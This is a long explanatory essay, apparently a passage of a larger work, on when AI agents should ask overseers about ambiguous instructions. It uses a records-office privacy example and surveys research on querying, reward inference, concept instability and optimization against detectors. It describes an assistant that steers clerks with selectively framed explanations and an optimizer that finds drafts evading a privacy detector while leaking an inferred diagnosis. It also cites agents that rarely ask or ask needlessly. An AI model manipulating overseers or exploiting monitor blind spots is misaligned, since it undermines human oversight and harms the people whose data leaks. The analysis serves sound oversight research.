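If the four candidate meanings of "private" are equally likely, the blood test has a 50% chance of being private. As before, sending out a private record is as bad as making 50 checks. If the delay from withholding a harmless document is as bad as making 4 checks, sending the blood test has an expected loss of 25 checks and withholding it has an expected loss of 2, so the assistant would withhold it if it couldn't ask. If the clerk's answer is always right, asking avoids that loss of 2 checks and takes only 1 check, so asking is better than withholding.

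That gain is small for one document, but the same answer applies to all 35 unmarked health records, which raises its value to 70 checks. An answer is only worth something if it could change a decision. The assistant would withhold the records if it heard nothing, so the whole gain comes from the possibility that the clerk says "not private".

Suppose there are also 35 marked menus, and that sending out a private menu would be only as bad as 2 checks. The assistant would send them, with an expected loss of 1 check each, so an answer about them is worth 35 checks. Either question would cut the four candidates to two, but the one about the blood test is worth twice as much. The number of candidates a question eliminates is therefore only a rough guide to its value. All these figures assume that the 35 documents are alike in every way that matters, which is the same risk the office takes when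 it groups alarms.

### How many questions it takes

Four questions are enough to identify the right one of 16 equally likely candidates if each answer rules out half of those that remain. Suppose the office is unsure which of four features can make an unmarked document private by itself: a salary, a home address, a photograph or union membership. The possible combinations give 2⁴ = 16 candidates. Asking whether a letter that contains only a salary is private rules out eight of them, and asking about one such letter for each feature identifies the right candidate.

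Real documents rarely split the candidates evenly. A personnel file may contain all four features, in which case 15 of the 16 candidates classify it as private. If the clerk agrees, the answer eliminates only one candidate. A document with two of the features splits the candidates twelve to four, which leaves ten on average, compared with eight for an even split. In the worst case, every answer eliminates a single candidate, and the assistant needs up to 15 questions, or 8.4 on average.

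The disagreement coefficient measures this difficulty for a whole set of candidates. Let D(r) be the share of cases that remain in dispute among the candidates that differ from the right one on at most a share r of cases. For a target error ε, the coefficient is

θ(ε) = the largest value of D(r)/r for any r above ε.

Suppose privacy depended only on whether a sensitivity score, spread evenly from 0 to 1, exceeded some unknown threshold. Candidate rules with an error of at most 1% would disagree only on scores within 0.01 of the right threshold, which is 2% of cases, so θ would be 2. Now suppose there are 100 equally common types of document, and for each type there is a rival rule that differs from the right one only on that type. Each rival has an error of 1%, but together they put every document in dispute, so θ is 100. To reach an error of ε, a learner that asks only about disputed cases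 needs a number of questions that grows roughly with θ · log(1/ε).

A learner can avoid bad splits by using a membership query, which asks about a case it has made up, such as a letter containing nothing but a salary, whereas a pool learner can ask only about documents it has found. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) studies when a large enough pool makes invented cases unnecessary. The results concern rules that weigh n features and separate the cases with a flat boundary. For these rules, invented cases reduce the number of questions to about n · log(1/ε).

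When the boundary passes through a fixed point, a learner that picks its questions from a pool of cases can nearly match this under two conditions. No flat slice through that point may contain a positive share of the cases, and every range of directions from the point, or the opposite range, must contain some cases. If either condition fails, then for some distributions the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data. At a target error of 0.1%, ignoring constants, that means roughly 1,000 questions instead of 10.

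Even when both conditions hold, the learner may have to search an enormous number of unlabelled cases to find useful ones. Sharma proves that no search limit set in advance is enough for every such distribution. The disagreement coefficient helps identify where the difficulty arises. For one broad family of distributions, it stays small when extreme cases are rare enough, but with heavier tails both the coefficient and the number of labels rise to about 1/ε.

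The original office archive fails the second condition because no document had a mark without health content, or health content without a mark. Waiting for such a document could take months. An invented letter avoids the wait, but a clerk may find it hard to judge without knowing who would receive it and why, so the question should include those details.

### Treating an instruction as evidence

The candidates also need probabilities. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The probability of the written reward, given the true one, is proportional to

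exp(β · expected true reward of the behaviour it produces in training),

where β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible true reward. If two true rewards favour the same behaviour in training, the written reward can't separate them. An assistant told to withhold marked documents should therefore keep "about health" as a possible meaning too.

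Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. In one version, two sensors agreed about every type of ground in training. The test maps also contained lava, which looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took its written reward literally could head for the lava. A robot that considered several possible rewards and planned for the worst of them went to a target on which both sensors agreed. This is close to case C. However, such a robot avoids everything its designer didn't foresee, including a pot of gold. The researchers expected that solving this would require follow-up questions to the designer.

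Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) added those questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice builds an assistant that buys flights. She remembers to penalise stops and high prices but forgets overnight flights, because her assistant never wrongly chose one in training. The improved assistant asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy an $8 daytime flight and one that would buy a $6 overnight flight. She would prefer the $7 non-stop daytime flight from training to either, but her choice between them reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight, which her best choices alone would never have shown.

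The assistant picks the question with the highest expected information gain,

gain = H(Alice's answer) − average of H(Alice's answer, if the true reward were known).

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for epistemic uncertainty, so it adds no value for answers that are unpredictable only because Alice would choose almost at random. However, it doesn't account for stakes, so it would rank the blood test and the marked menu equally.

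In simulations, small questions chosen at random gave better results in new environments than the original method after as few as five answers. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further. A person could also adjust the weight of one feature at a time while the rest stayed fixed, which is easier than comparing two rewards that differ in many ways. But a program generated all the answers, so the experiments do not show how well people would answer such questions. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment.

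### Agents that ask before they act

Another approach forbids the agent from guessing. In the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework, which Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced, a learner may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times, but every other answer has to be accurate. In the simplest version, the learner keeps a list of candidates and asks whenever they disagree. Each reply rules out at least one candidate, so a learner that starts with 16 asks at most 15 questions, whatever order the documents arrive in.

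A learner that refuses to guess may have to ask a very large number of questions. Suppose a document is private only if it has every feature on some unknown list drawn from 20 possibilities. A learner that is allowed mistakes can find the list after making at most 21, but one that must never be wrong may need on the order of 2¹⁰ questions, or about 1,000. Noisy answers also increase the number of questions. To estimate the share of clerks who would call a file private to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, the KWIK method needs 185 answers about that one file.

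In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent asks for help more often when its leading models disagree. It keeps a probability for each model of how a human demonstrator behaves. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose there are two leading models, and one gives a 90% probability that the demonstrator would send the blood test while the other gives 20%. The agent sends it with probability 20%, withholds it with probability 10% (the lower of 10% and 80%), and asks the demonstrator to choose in the remaining 70% of cases.

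The agent asks less and less over time, and there is a limit on how much more likely an event can become when the agent acts instead of the demonstrator. In a toy example, an agent recommended restaurants to three demanding clients, choosing among about half a million models of its demonstrator. It asked roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps (1.5%), and no client left in any of 20 runs. Most steps required no recommendation, and the agent asked on about 4% of those that did.

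In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study mistakes that nobody can undo. They prove that without some limit on how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be, any agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would have avoided it. Safety becomes possible with such a limit if the mentor's advice also carries over between similar situations. This means that using advice from situation s′ in situation s raises the risk by at most L · ‖s − s′‖, where L is a constant and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the situations.

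*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also do their job well. When the agent considers an action, it asks the mentor for help unless the mentor has already advised that action in a situation within a set distance of the current one. Over T steps, both the number of questions and the total shortfall from the mentor's performance grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so both become negligible per step if T is large enough.

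How large is "large enough" depends heavily on the number of features. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the formula gives about 32,000 questions with one feature, 534,000 with ten and 934,000 with a hundred. Language models represent a document with thousands of features. The method also needs exact distances, which amounts to having a perfect novelty detector. The researchers acknowledge these limits and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

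### What each method expects of the overseer

| Method | When the agent asks | What it assumes about the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | never; it avoids uncertain outcomes | writes rewards that work well in training, apart from random errors |
| Active inverse reward design | when a question has the highest expected information gain | picks nearly the best option, with a known tendency to err |
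| KWIK | when the remaining candidates disagree | gives correct answers, or errors that average out |
| Cautious imitation | when the leading models disagree | behaves according to one of the models the agent considers |
| Asking for help to avoid catastrophe | when no similar advice exists | follows a fixed policy and answers before the agent acts |

Neither of the last two methods requires a perfect overseer, but their guarantees are only relative to what that overseer would do. If the clerk would send the blood test, an agent that also sends it meets the standard. Assuming that the overseer's policy is fixed is also a strong assumption, since people's views of privacy can change once they see what an AI system can infer.

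Two other papers relax some of these demands. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that pays for experts' answers and learns to correct them. In one example, an expert's answers are always too high, by between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the context, so the learner can use them once it has worked out how much to subtract. Working that out requires some record of right answers, which the office lacks for disputed cases. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. That would cover the hours when nobody is at work, although the guarantee again weakens rapidly as the number of features grows.

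### When no candidate explains the answers

Before acting on an answer, the assistant should check whether any of its candidates predicted it. Suppose the clerk says that the blood test is private and the marked menu is not. That leaves only the candidate "about someone's health". If the clerk then approves a press release about the director's hip operation, no candidate is left, because the office cares whether the information is already public, and none of the candidates included that.

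A single surprising answer could also be a mistake. If clerks independently make mistakes 5% of the time, the chance that three would all wrongly approve the press release is one in 8,000. Asking two more clerks is an easy way to tell a mistake from a missing feature, provided they don't share a misunderstanding.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this check into a continuous estimate. Their robot considers several possible goals θ, each of which assigns a cost C to a person's movement, and assumes that

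P(movement | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · C).

Other methods usually fix β, which measures how closely people follow their goals. Here the robot estimates β together with the goal, θ. If even the best-fitting goal requires a low β, the person seems to act at random under every goal in the robot's model. More likely, the person wants something the robot can't represent.

The same idea works for yes-or-no answers if the clerk gives the predicted answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)). A candidate that predicts nine of the clerk's ten answers has an estimated β of 2.2. If the best candidate predicts only five, its estimated β is 0, and no candidate predicts the answers better than chance.

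Twelve people guided a robot arm that was carrying a cup of coffee. The robot knew about features such as its distance from a laptop and from the table, but not its distance from the person. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 movements gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, the robot's confidence was correctly low for every goal.

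Two other tests exposed weaknesses. From a different starting point, some movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot confidently concluded that the laptop mattered. It had used a feature it knew in place of the one it lacked, just as a mark can stand in for health content. The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup near the table. The robot knew that feature, but people lowered the cup gradually instead of pushing it straight down, so a single movement could look poorly explained. Combining all 12 movements pointed to the right goal.

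Bobu and colleagues also warn that richer sets of candidates make a missing feature harder to notice, because one of the candidates can usually explain any single input. Four perfectly chosen questions are the fewest that can single out one of the office's 16 candidates. They have 16 possible sets of answers, and each set fits exactly one candidate, so the assistant would always find a perfect match, even if all 16 candidates were wrong. To check the match, it needs at least one more question whose answer could contradict the remaining candidate.

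In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks a person to teach it a new feature when its confidence falls below a threshold. The person uses "feature traces", a method from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), leading the robot from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak. A clerk could similarly order documents from a secret diagnosis, to a diagnosis that colleagues know about, to a press release. This assumes that people know which aspect they were correcting, which is reasonable for a coffee cup near somebody's shirt but less reasonable for a vague sense that a file shouldn't leave the building.

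### Whether language-model agents ask

The formal methods assume an agent that follows their rules for asking. Language-model agents mostly decide for themselves when to ask, and several 2026 tests measured how often they do so when instructions are incomplete. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of simulated office work. Important details were missing, but the models had a tool for questioning the user.

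| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Sessions with none | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 48% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 77% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 100% | – |

Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking matters less than the size of the gaps. An agent can succeed without asking if it guesses correctly or finds the detail elsewhere. But the timing is worrying even for the agents that did ask, since one that first asks halfway through a session may already have sent the file. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible early action, such as sending a message or deleting a record, limits every later correction.

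These sessions can't measure needless questions, because every task was unclear and an agent that always asked would have scored 100%. To measure them, a builder also needs matching tasks with complete instructions. Suppose one task in five is unclear, and an agent asks in 52% of the unclear tasks and 10% of the clear ones. In about 43% of the sessions where it asks, it would have no need to. The rate on unclear tasks alone would not show this. Gopher's question "What's 6?" shows that a model can learn to ask out of habit.

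The rates also depend on the harness, the software that assembles the model's context and manages its tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) adapted 48 tasks so that information was ambiguous or missing, and ran them with different combinations of model and harness. The same change to the harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. An office should therefore test the combination it plans to use.

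*LHAW* (2026) comes closer to measuring the value of asking. It removes details from long tasks, then records how much performance drops and how much of that loss agents recover when they can question a simulated user. It also varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be. An agent that asks often but recovers little is asking the wrong things, which a count of questions would not show. However, the simulated user can see the original instructions, so the missing detail always exists and the user always knows it.

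## When the people asked do not know the answer either

A real clerk, unlike a simulated user, may not know the answer to a question about case D, because nobody in the office has had to decide whether a guess that someone has diabetes counts as a health record.

Armstrong separates two situations that look alike to an agent. In one, people have a preference but haven't conveyed it in enough detail. In the other, the preference itself is underdefined because people have never formed a view that covers the case. More feedback resolves only the first. When the clerk says that the unmarked health record in case C is private, the assistant learns something about what the office already wanted. In case D, the clerk may be partly forming a preference while seeming to report one.

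Most methods for choosing which questions to ask people assume that one candidate meaning is right and treat each answer as evidence about which one. They can therefore settle on a meaning even when the people asked have none in mind.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described the problem in 1945 and called it open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. The way people have used "cat" so far doesn't determine whether we should call this animal a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

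Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. They can't remove open texture this way, because they can't foresee which cases will raise new doubts. The distinction is not always clear, and Shapiro (2025) concedes that the usual definition of open texture may also cover borderline cases of vague words. "Mother" was precise enough while the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. Once technology lets different women do these things, asking which is the real mother is fruitless. Shapiro and Roberts trace many such cases to a failed presupposition, which is very close to Armstrong's account of features that stop occurring together.

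Some philosophers think that scientific terms such as "gold" are exempt. On their view, the word refers to whatever underlying nature the known samples share, so the question of whether a puzzling new sample is gold has a right answer that scientists haven't found yet. In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami makes the related criticism that Waismann doesn't properly separate what a word means from what anybody can know. The office has the same difficulty with case D, since it is hard to tell whether a question has no answer or just one that nobody has found. One practical test is to ask the people who disagree which facts would change their minds. If they accept all the same facts and still disagree, further investigation is unlikely to help.

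Lawyers know this problem from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), which gives the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concludes that a general word must have a core of settled meaning and will also have a penumbra of debatable cases (passage reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory*). This suggests a simple policy in which an agent acts in core cases and asks about debatable ones.

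Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied with an example that Schauer recounts. Suppose a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. The records office could face the same problem if an ambulance crew urgently needs their patient's marked health record. All four candidate meanings classify that record as private, so a disagreement detector would not flag the case and the assistant would withhold the record. Doubt about a rule's purpose can therefore arise even in a case that has every typical feature.

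### How ventilators split the concept of death

Death is a well-documented example of a concept that split into several for experts as well as for everyone else. For most of history, the heart, lungs and brain failed within a short time of one another. Kozlov (2023) explains that a stopped heart killed the brain in minutes, and the loss of all brain function soon stopped the heart. Doctors could therefore use the heartbeat as their test without deciding which of these failures was death.

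*History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) describes how this changed. The first successful defibrillation of a human heart, in 1947, showed that a stopped heart could be restarted. Mass-produced ventilators, available from 1955, could keep patients breathing when their brains no longer triggered breaths. In 1954, Robert Schwab, a neurologist in Boston, had already examined a patient on a respirator who had no reflexes, no spontaneous breathing and no measurable brain activity, but whose heart was still beating. Schwab's team decided that the patient was dead and turned the respirator off. Five years later, the French doctors Mollaret and Goulon described similar patients as "beyond coma" but were reluctant to call them dead.

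The courts, meanwhile, thought the answer was clear. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas considered the case of a couple who had been in a car crash. The husband died at the scene and the wife died after 17 days in a coma. A petitioner offered medical evidence that they had died at the same moment, but the court refused to consider it, treating it as settled that someone who is unconscious but breathing is not dead.

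Ten years later, a committee of 13 people proposed a new criterion in Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). A patient would count as dead if doctors found

- no awareness and no response, even to intense pain,
- no movement during an hour of observation, and no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the respirator, and
- no reflexes.

Where the equipment was available, a flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs. They were then to declare death before turning off the respirator, because otherwise, the committee warned, they would be turning it off on someone who was legally alive.

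The committee gave two reasons for needing a definition. Permanent unconsciousness placed a heavy burden on patients, their families and hospitals short of beds, and obsolete criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Neither reason shows that these patients are dead. De Georgia argues that transplantation was not the main motive, but agrees that the committee never worked out a coherent account of why the loss of the brain amounts to death.

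The committee's members also changed their minds. Schwab, who had pronounced a patient dead in 1954, now urged the others to define irreversible coma rather than redefine death. The transplant surgeon Joseph Murray crossed out "irreversible coma" in a draft and wrote "death". The chairman, Henry Beecher, wavered between the two. Giacomini (1997) studied the committee's files in *A change of heart and a change of mind?* and rejected the idea that technology dictated the result. Medical researchers had disputed and negotiated many features of the syndrome throughout the 1960s.

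Better data did not end the argument over when a patient is dead. In a study of 187 patients who were in a coma, could not breathe unaided and had flat EEG recordings, 185 later had cardiac arrests, and the two survivors had drug intoxication. Doctors could therefore predict the outcome almost perfectly, but they could not tell from this whether the patients were already dead. British doctors adopted a criterion based on the brainstem in 1976, so a patient with some remaining activity in the cortex could be considered dead in Britain but not in the United States. A US model law of 1981 defined death as the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain".

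That wording is still in dispute, since some patients who meet the clinical tests have a working hypothalamus, the part of the brain that regulates hormones. The main theoretical argument has weakened too. A presidential commission argued that a body without a working brain stops being an integrated whole, but some such bodies kept functioning as a whole for longer than the argument implied. Robert Truog, a medical ethicist, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that it isn't entirely intuitive to equate permanent unconsciousness with death.

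OPB's *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death* (2024) reports a dispute over whether to abandon brain death, add a test of the hypothalamus, or leave the law alone. Either of the first two could reduce the supply of organs. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) places brain death at the centre of the controversy over revising the law. NYU Langone describes a survey of 41 organisations in which most of the medical ones wanted the law to match medical practice, but the commission responsible has paused its revision. A neurologist writes in Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer* that the unclear law can lead to long lawsuits over whether someone is alive.

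Before ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped at nearly the same time, so people did not have to decide which of these "death" referred to. Ventilators made that decision necessary without changing what anyone had meant by the word. An assistant that can infer illnesses from shopping data creates the same problem for "health record", because information about a person's illnesses can now come from outside their medical files.

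### People disagree without knowing it

Clerks in the same office may not share even an ordinary understanding of "private". *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people share much simpler concepts. Its 1,799 participants answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half US politicians. Each participant saw 36 pairs twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

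People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. Carelessness can't explain that gap, because if everyone shared one view and only slipped occasionally, two people would agree about as often as one person agreed with themselves. From the pattern of answers, the researchers estimated that the population holds at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of even common concepts. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether descriptions such as "smart" applied to the same animals and politicians, gave similar estimates.

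The participants were mostly unaware of this. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, and most thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer. Judging similarity is different from deciding whether to release a file, and the forced choices probably exaggerated disagreement, since a finch isn't much like either a whale or a penguin. But the result is a reason not to rely on asking a single clerk "Are you sure?", because people with unusual views are often sure that others share them.

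### Concepts that move with the cases people see

A single person's concept can also change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range fell in steps from 50% to 6% for half of the students. These students began calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the students for whom the share stayed at 50% did not.

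The effect survived several attempts to remove it.

| Study | Participants analysed | What changed | Did the concept shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | blue dots gradually became rare | yes, it widened |
| 2 | 39 | the researchers warned people that this would happen | yes, it widened |
| 3 | 91 | they asked some people to stay consistent, and offered some of those a bonus | yes, it widened |
| 4 | 37 | for some people, blue dots became rare abruptly | yes, it widened |
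| 5 | 22 | blue dots became more common | yes, it narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | threatening faces became rare | yes, it widened |
| 7 | 84 | unethical research proposals became rare | yes, it widened |

In study 3, some participants could earn $10 by being among the five most consistent. The shift was smaller in this group but didn't disappear. Asking participants to be consistent without paying them did not reduce the shift.

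Study 7 comes closest to testing a value concept. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which other people had already rated. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it cures it. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A successful detector could affect an office's clerks the same way by removing the flagrant leaks. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether widening a concept this way is good or bad in society. A stricter standard might be an improvement, but it is a problem for the office if the standard changes without anyone deciding to change it.

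Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite later work that found the effect in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also trained a very small neural network on labelled examples from a category that became rare, and its judgements shifted in the opposite direction from people's. On a test with few members of that category, it recognised only 61% of them and almost never applied the label wrongly. Language models may behave differently, but an office that uses both people and an automated reviewer shouldn't assume that their standards will drift in the same direction.

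Telling people the right answer after each case also reverses the shift, as Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. Their 51 participants widened "blue" when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they did. Those who began with feedback kept some of the stricter standard after it stopped. With invented shape categories called "Bouba" and "Kiki", the standard learned from feedback carried over so strongly that the category did not widen after feedback stopped. Case D has no right answer to give as feedback. If a manager corrects the clerks anyway, they will probably become more consistent, but their agreement will show only that they have learned the manager's rule.

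### Preferences that depend on the question

The wording of a question can also determine the answer. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the safe option as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When they described the same option as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it. Psychologists take results like this as evidence that people construct some preferences while answering, rather than recalling ones they already had.

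For case D, the assistant could ask "May I send this shopping history to the insurer?" or "May I send the insurer a file that suggests this customer has diabetes?" If a clerk says yes to the first and no to the second, it may be only because the second contains more information. A test for a constructed preference has to state the same facts in both versions. For example, the assistant could ask whether to release the file in one version and whether to withhold it in the other.

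### How to recognise a question without an answer

The agent can't see whether the overseer has a settled preference, but it can look for signs in the answers. The dispute over death shows all four signs below. Each sign can also have an ordinary cause, so the agent needs to check it.

| Sign | In the dispute over death | Ordinary cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers disagree | about 15% of more than 400 neurologists in an early survey kept the heart-based definition | someone lacks a fact or was careless | give everyone the same facts and ask again |
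| One person reverses | Schwab declared a patient dead, then opposed redefining death | tiredness or new information | repeat the case days later, reworded but with the same facts |
| The answer takes very long | the revision of the US law has stalled | the overseer is busy | compare with the same person's time on ordinary questions |
| People appeal to conflicting reasons | neurologists in a later survey had no consistent rationale | several good reasons support one answer | ask about a case where those reasons conflict |

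Delay is the weakest of these signs, because people can also take a long time to answer a hard question that has a good answer. The most informative comparison, used in the study by Marti and colleagues, is between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. If both rates are high, the question probably has a shared answer. If both are low, people may be guessing, tired or making up their preferences on the spot. If people usually agree with themselves but rarely with each other, that suggests a stable dispute. Repeating a question after only a few minutes can overstate self-consistency, because people remember what they said.

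A few unanimous answers are weaker evidence than they look. If the population splits evenly, three clerks will all agree a quarter of the time, and five will agree one time in 16. If the question has a right answer and each clerk independently errs 5% of the time, five clerks will be unanimous about 77% of the time. Five answers distinguish these two cases fairly well if the clerks answer before talking to each other. But clerks who had the same training may share a view that the customers would reject, and asking more of them will not reveal this.

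These signs depend on people, so they don't become more reliable as AI systems improve. However, questions like case D will probably become more common.

### How one answer becomes a policy

Suppose the office would split evenly on case D, and the assistant asks a clerk who says "not private". The clerk is confident and would give the same answer tomorrow. The answer is still noise, because asking another clerk, or wording the question differently, could just as easily have produced the opposite.

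An assistant that begins with even odds and assumes that clerks are right 95% of the time will now be 95% sure. If it asks the same clerk twice more, gets the same answer and treats the replies as independent, it will be 99.99% sure and stop asking, although it has only heard one person's opinion three times. Case D comes up 30 times a month, so after a year the archive contains 360 shopping files that the assistant has released as "not private". When the office trains the next version on that archive, the 360 labels will be consistent, but they all go back to one accidental answer. The models in an ensemble will label such files the same way, novelty detectors will not flag them, and new clerks who learn the job from past decisions will probably give the same answer.

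Each of these later signals seems to confirm the first answer, but none is independent of it. To avoid treating them as separate evidence, the office has to record who gave each answer, the wording of the question, and which later labels the assistant derived from the answer. In training, the 360 labels should count as one answer.

### What the office can do instead

Asking several overseers is the simplest remedy, because it exposes a disagreement that one confident person's answer would hide. It also takes more of the reviewers' already scarce attention, so it suits questions that will recur or have high stakes. The result of a majority vote can hide the disagreement again. If 60% of people think such files are private and 40% don't, the majority of a random panel of five will side with the minority view about 32% of the time. The office should therefore keep the individual votes as well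 as the result.

Deliberation can do more than voting if people are using one word for different things. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values, and that people align their concepts partly through conversation. Clerks may discover that one of them uses a word to mean "contains a diagnosis" while another uses it to mean "could embarrass the customer". But the evidence they review mostly concerns coordination and mutual understanding, and people can understand each other and still disagree about what to do. People may also agree out of deference to the most senior person present. The Harvard committee deliberated for months and still left its central question vague. Collecting private answers before the discussion at least shows how far people moved.

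Another response is to replace the word. Shapiro and Roberts list three ways in which a community can deal with an unforeseen case: decide it, let the word take on several meanings, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". The office could stop asking whether a shopping file is private and write separate rules for files that state a diagnosis and files that allow someone to infer one. Clerks may find these narrower questions easier, but somebody still has to decide what the second rule should be, and the new terms can later take on several meanings too.

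A provisional answer lets work continue. The office might withhold shopping files for six months, record its reasons and set a date to review the decision. This acknowledges that the question is still open and provides experience that may help to settle it. But people come to rely on provisional answers. Hospitals and transplant services have organised themselves around the 1981 model law for decades, which is partly why it is so difficult to change. Setting a review date does little unless the rule expires when nobody renews it.

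The office can also let overseers answer "undecided" and record that as a separate label. Forcing a yes or no makes a disputed case look certain, and averaging the answers makes the dispute look like careless labelling. The assistant can learn from the "undecided" label to recognise similar disputes and send them to someone with authority to settle them. Meanwhile, it still has to either send or withhold the file. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that, while the border between life and death is unknown, doctors should lean towards treating the patient as alive. For the office, the cautious default is to withhold the file, since it can send it later but can't take it back. If withholding a harmless file is as bad as making 4 checks, as in the earlier example, withholding 30 files a month is at most as bad as making 120 checks. A cautious default does far more harm in the ambulance case or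 in transplantation, where waiting is itself harmful. Busy clerks may also choose "undecided" to avoid thinking, so someone should test whether they use it on questions with clear answers.

Finally, the assistant can explain the case, and it may need to, since a clerk who doesn't know that shopping data can reveal an illness can't sensibly judge case D. But even a true explanation can steer the answer. When describing the study of Amazon purchases, for example, the assistant could make the file sound harmless by reporting only the weak predictions of diabetes for households in general, or make it sound like a medical record by reporting only the much better predictions for people who lived alone.

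The office can measure this influence by writing two accurate explanations, one that stresses the reasons for release and one that stresses the reasons against, and showing each to a random half of the overseers. If the two groups answer alike, the emphasis probably isn't determining their answers. If they differ, the explanation at least partly created the preference. Even with 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points, so this test is practical only for important, recurring questions. For the rest, the office can ask for an answer before and after the explanation and give clerks both sides in a fixed format. These checks matter more as systems improve, because a more capable assistant can explain a case better but can also better predict which explanation will get a yes.

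## How optimization finds cases the detectors miss

If an assistant writes several explanations of a case and shows the clerk the one most likely to get a yes, that explanation may be far from typical. Choosing actions by their score has a similar effect. So far, breakdowns in the records office have come up by chance, as when somebody filed a health record without a mark. An optimizer, meaning any process that looks for options with a high score, makes breakdowns much more common because it tends to pick options that the scoring system overrates.

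### Why a search finds rare errors

Suppose the assistant also answers letters from outside the office. For each letter, it writes multiple drafts, discards any that the detector flags, and sends the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model favours informative replies and penalises releasing private material, but it has learned to treat material as private only if it is marked confidential. When an insurer asks about a customer's purchases, most drafts list a few items. One draft in 1,000 both adds that the customer probably has diabetes and gets past the detector. It is more informative than the others and uses no document marked confidential, so it gets the highest score.

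An assistant that sent a random draft would make this mistake once in 1,000 letters. If it writes 1,000 drafts and sends the one it rates highest, the chance that at least one draft contains the mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A better detector that removes 90% of these overrated drafts lowers the chance to 9.5%, but writing 10,000 drafts raises it back to 63%. To keep the chance at 10%, the detector would have to remove 89.5% of the overrated drafts when the assistant writes 1,000 drafts, 98.9% when it writes 10,000 and 99.99% when it writes a million.

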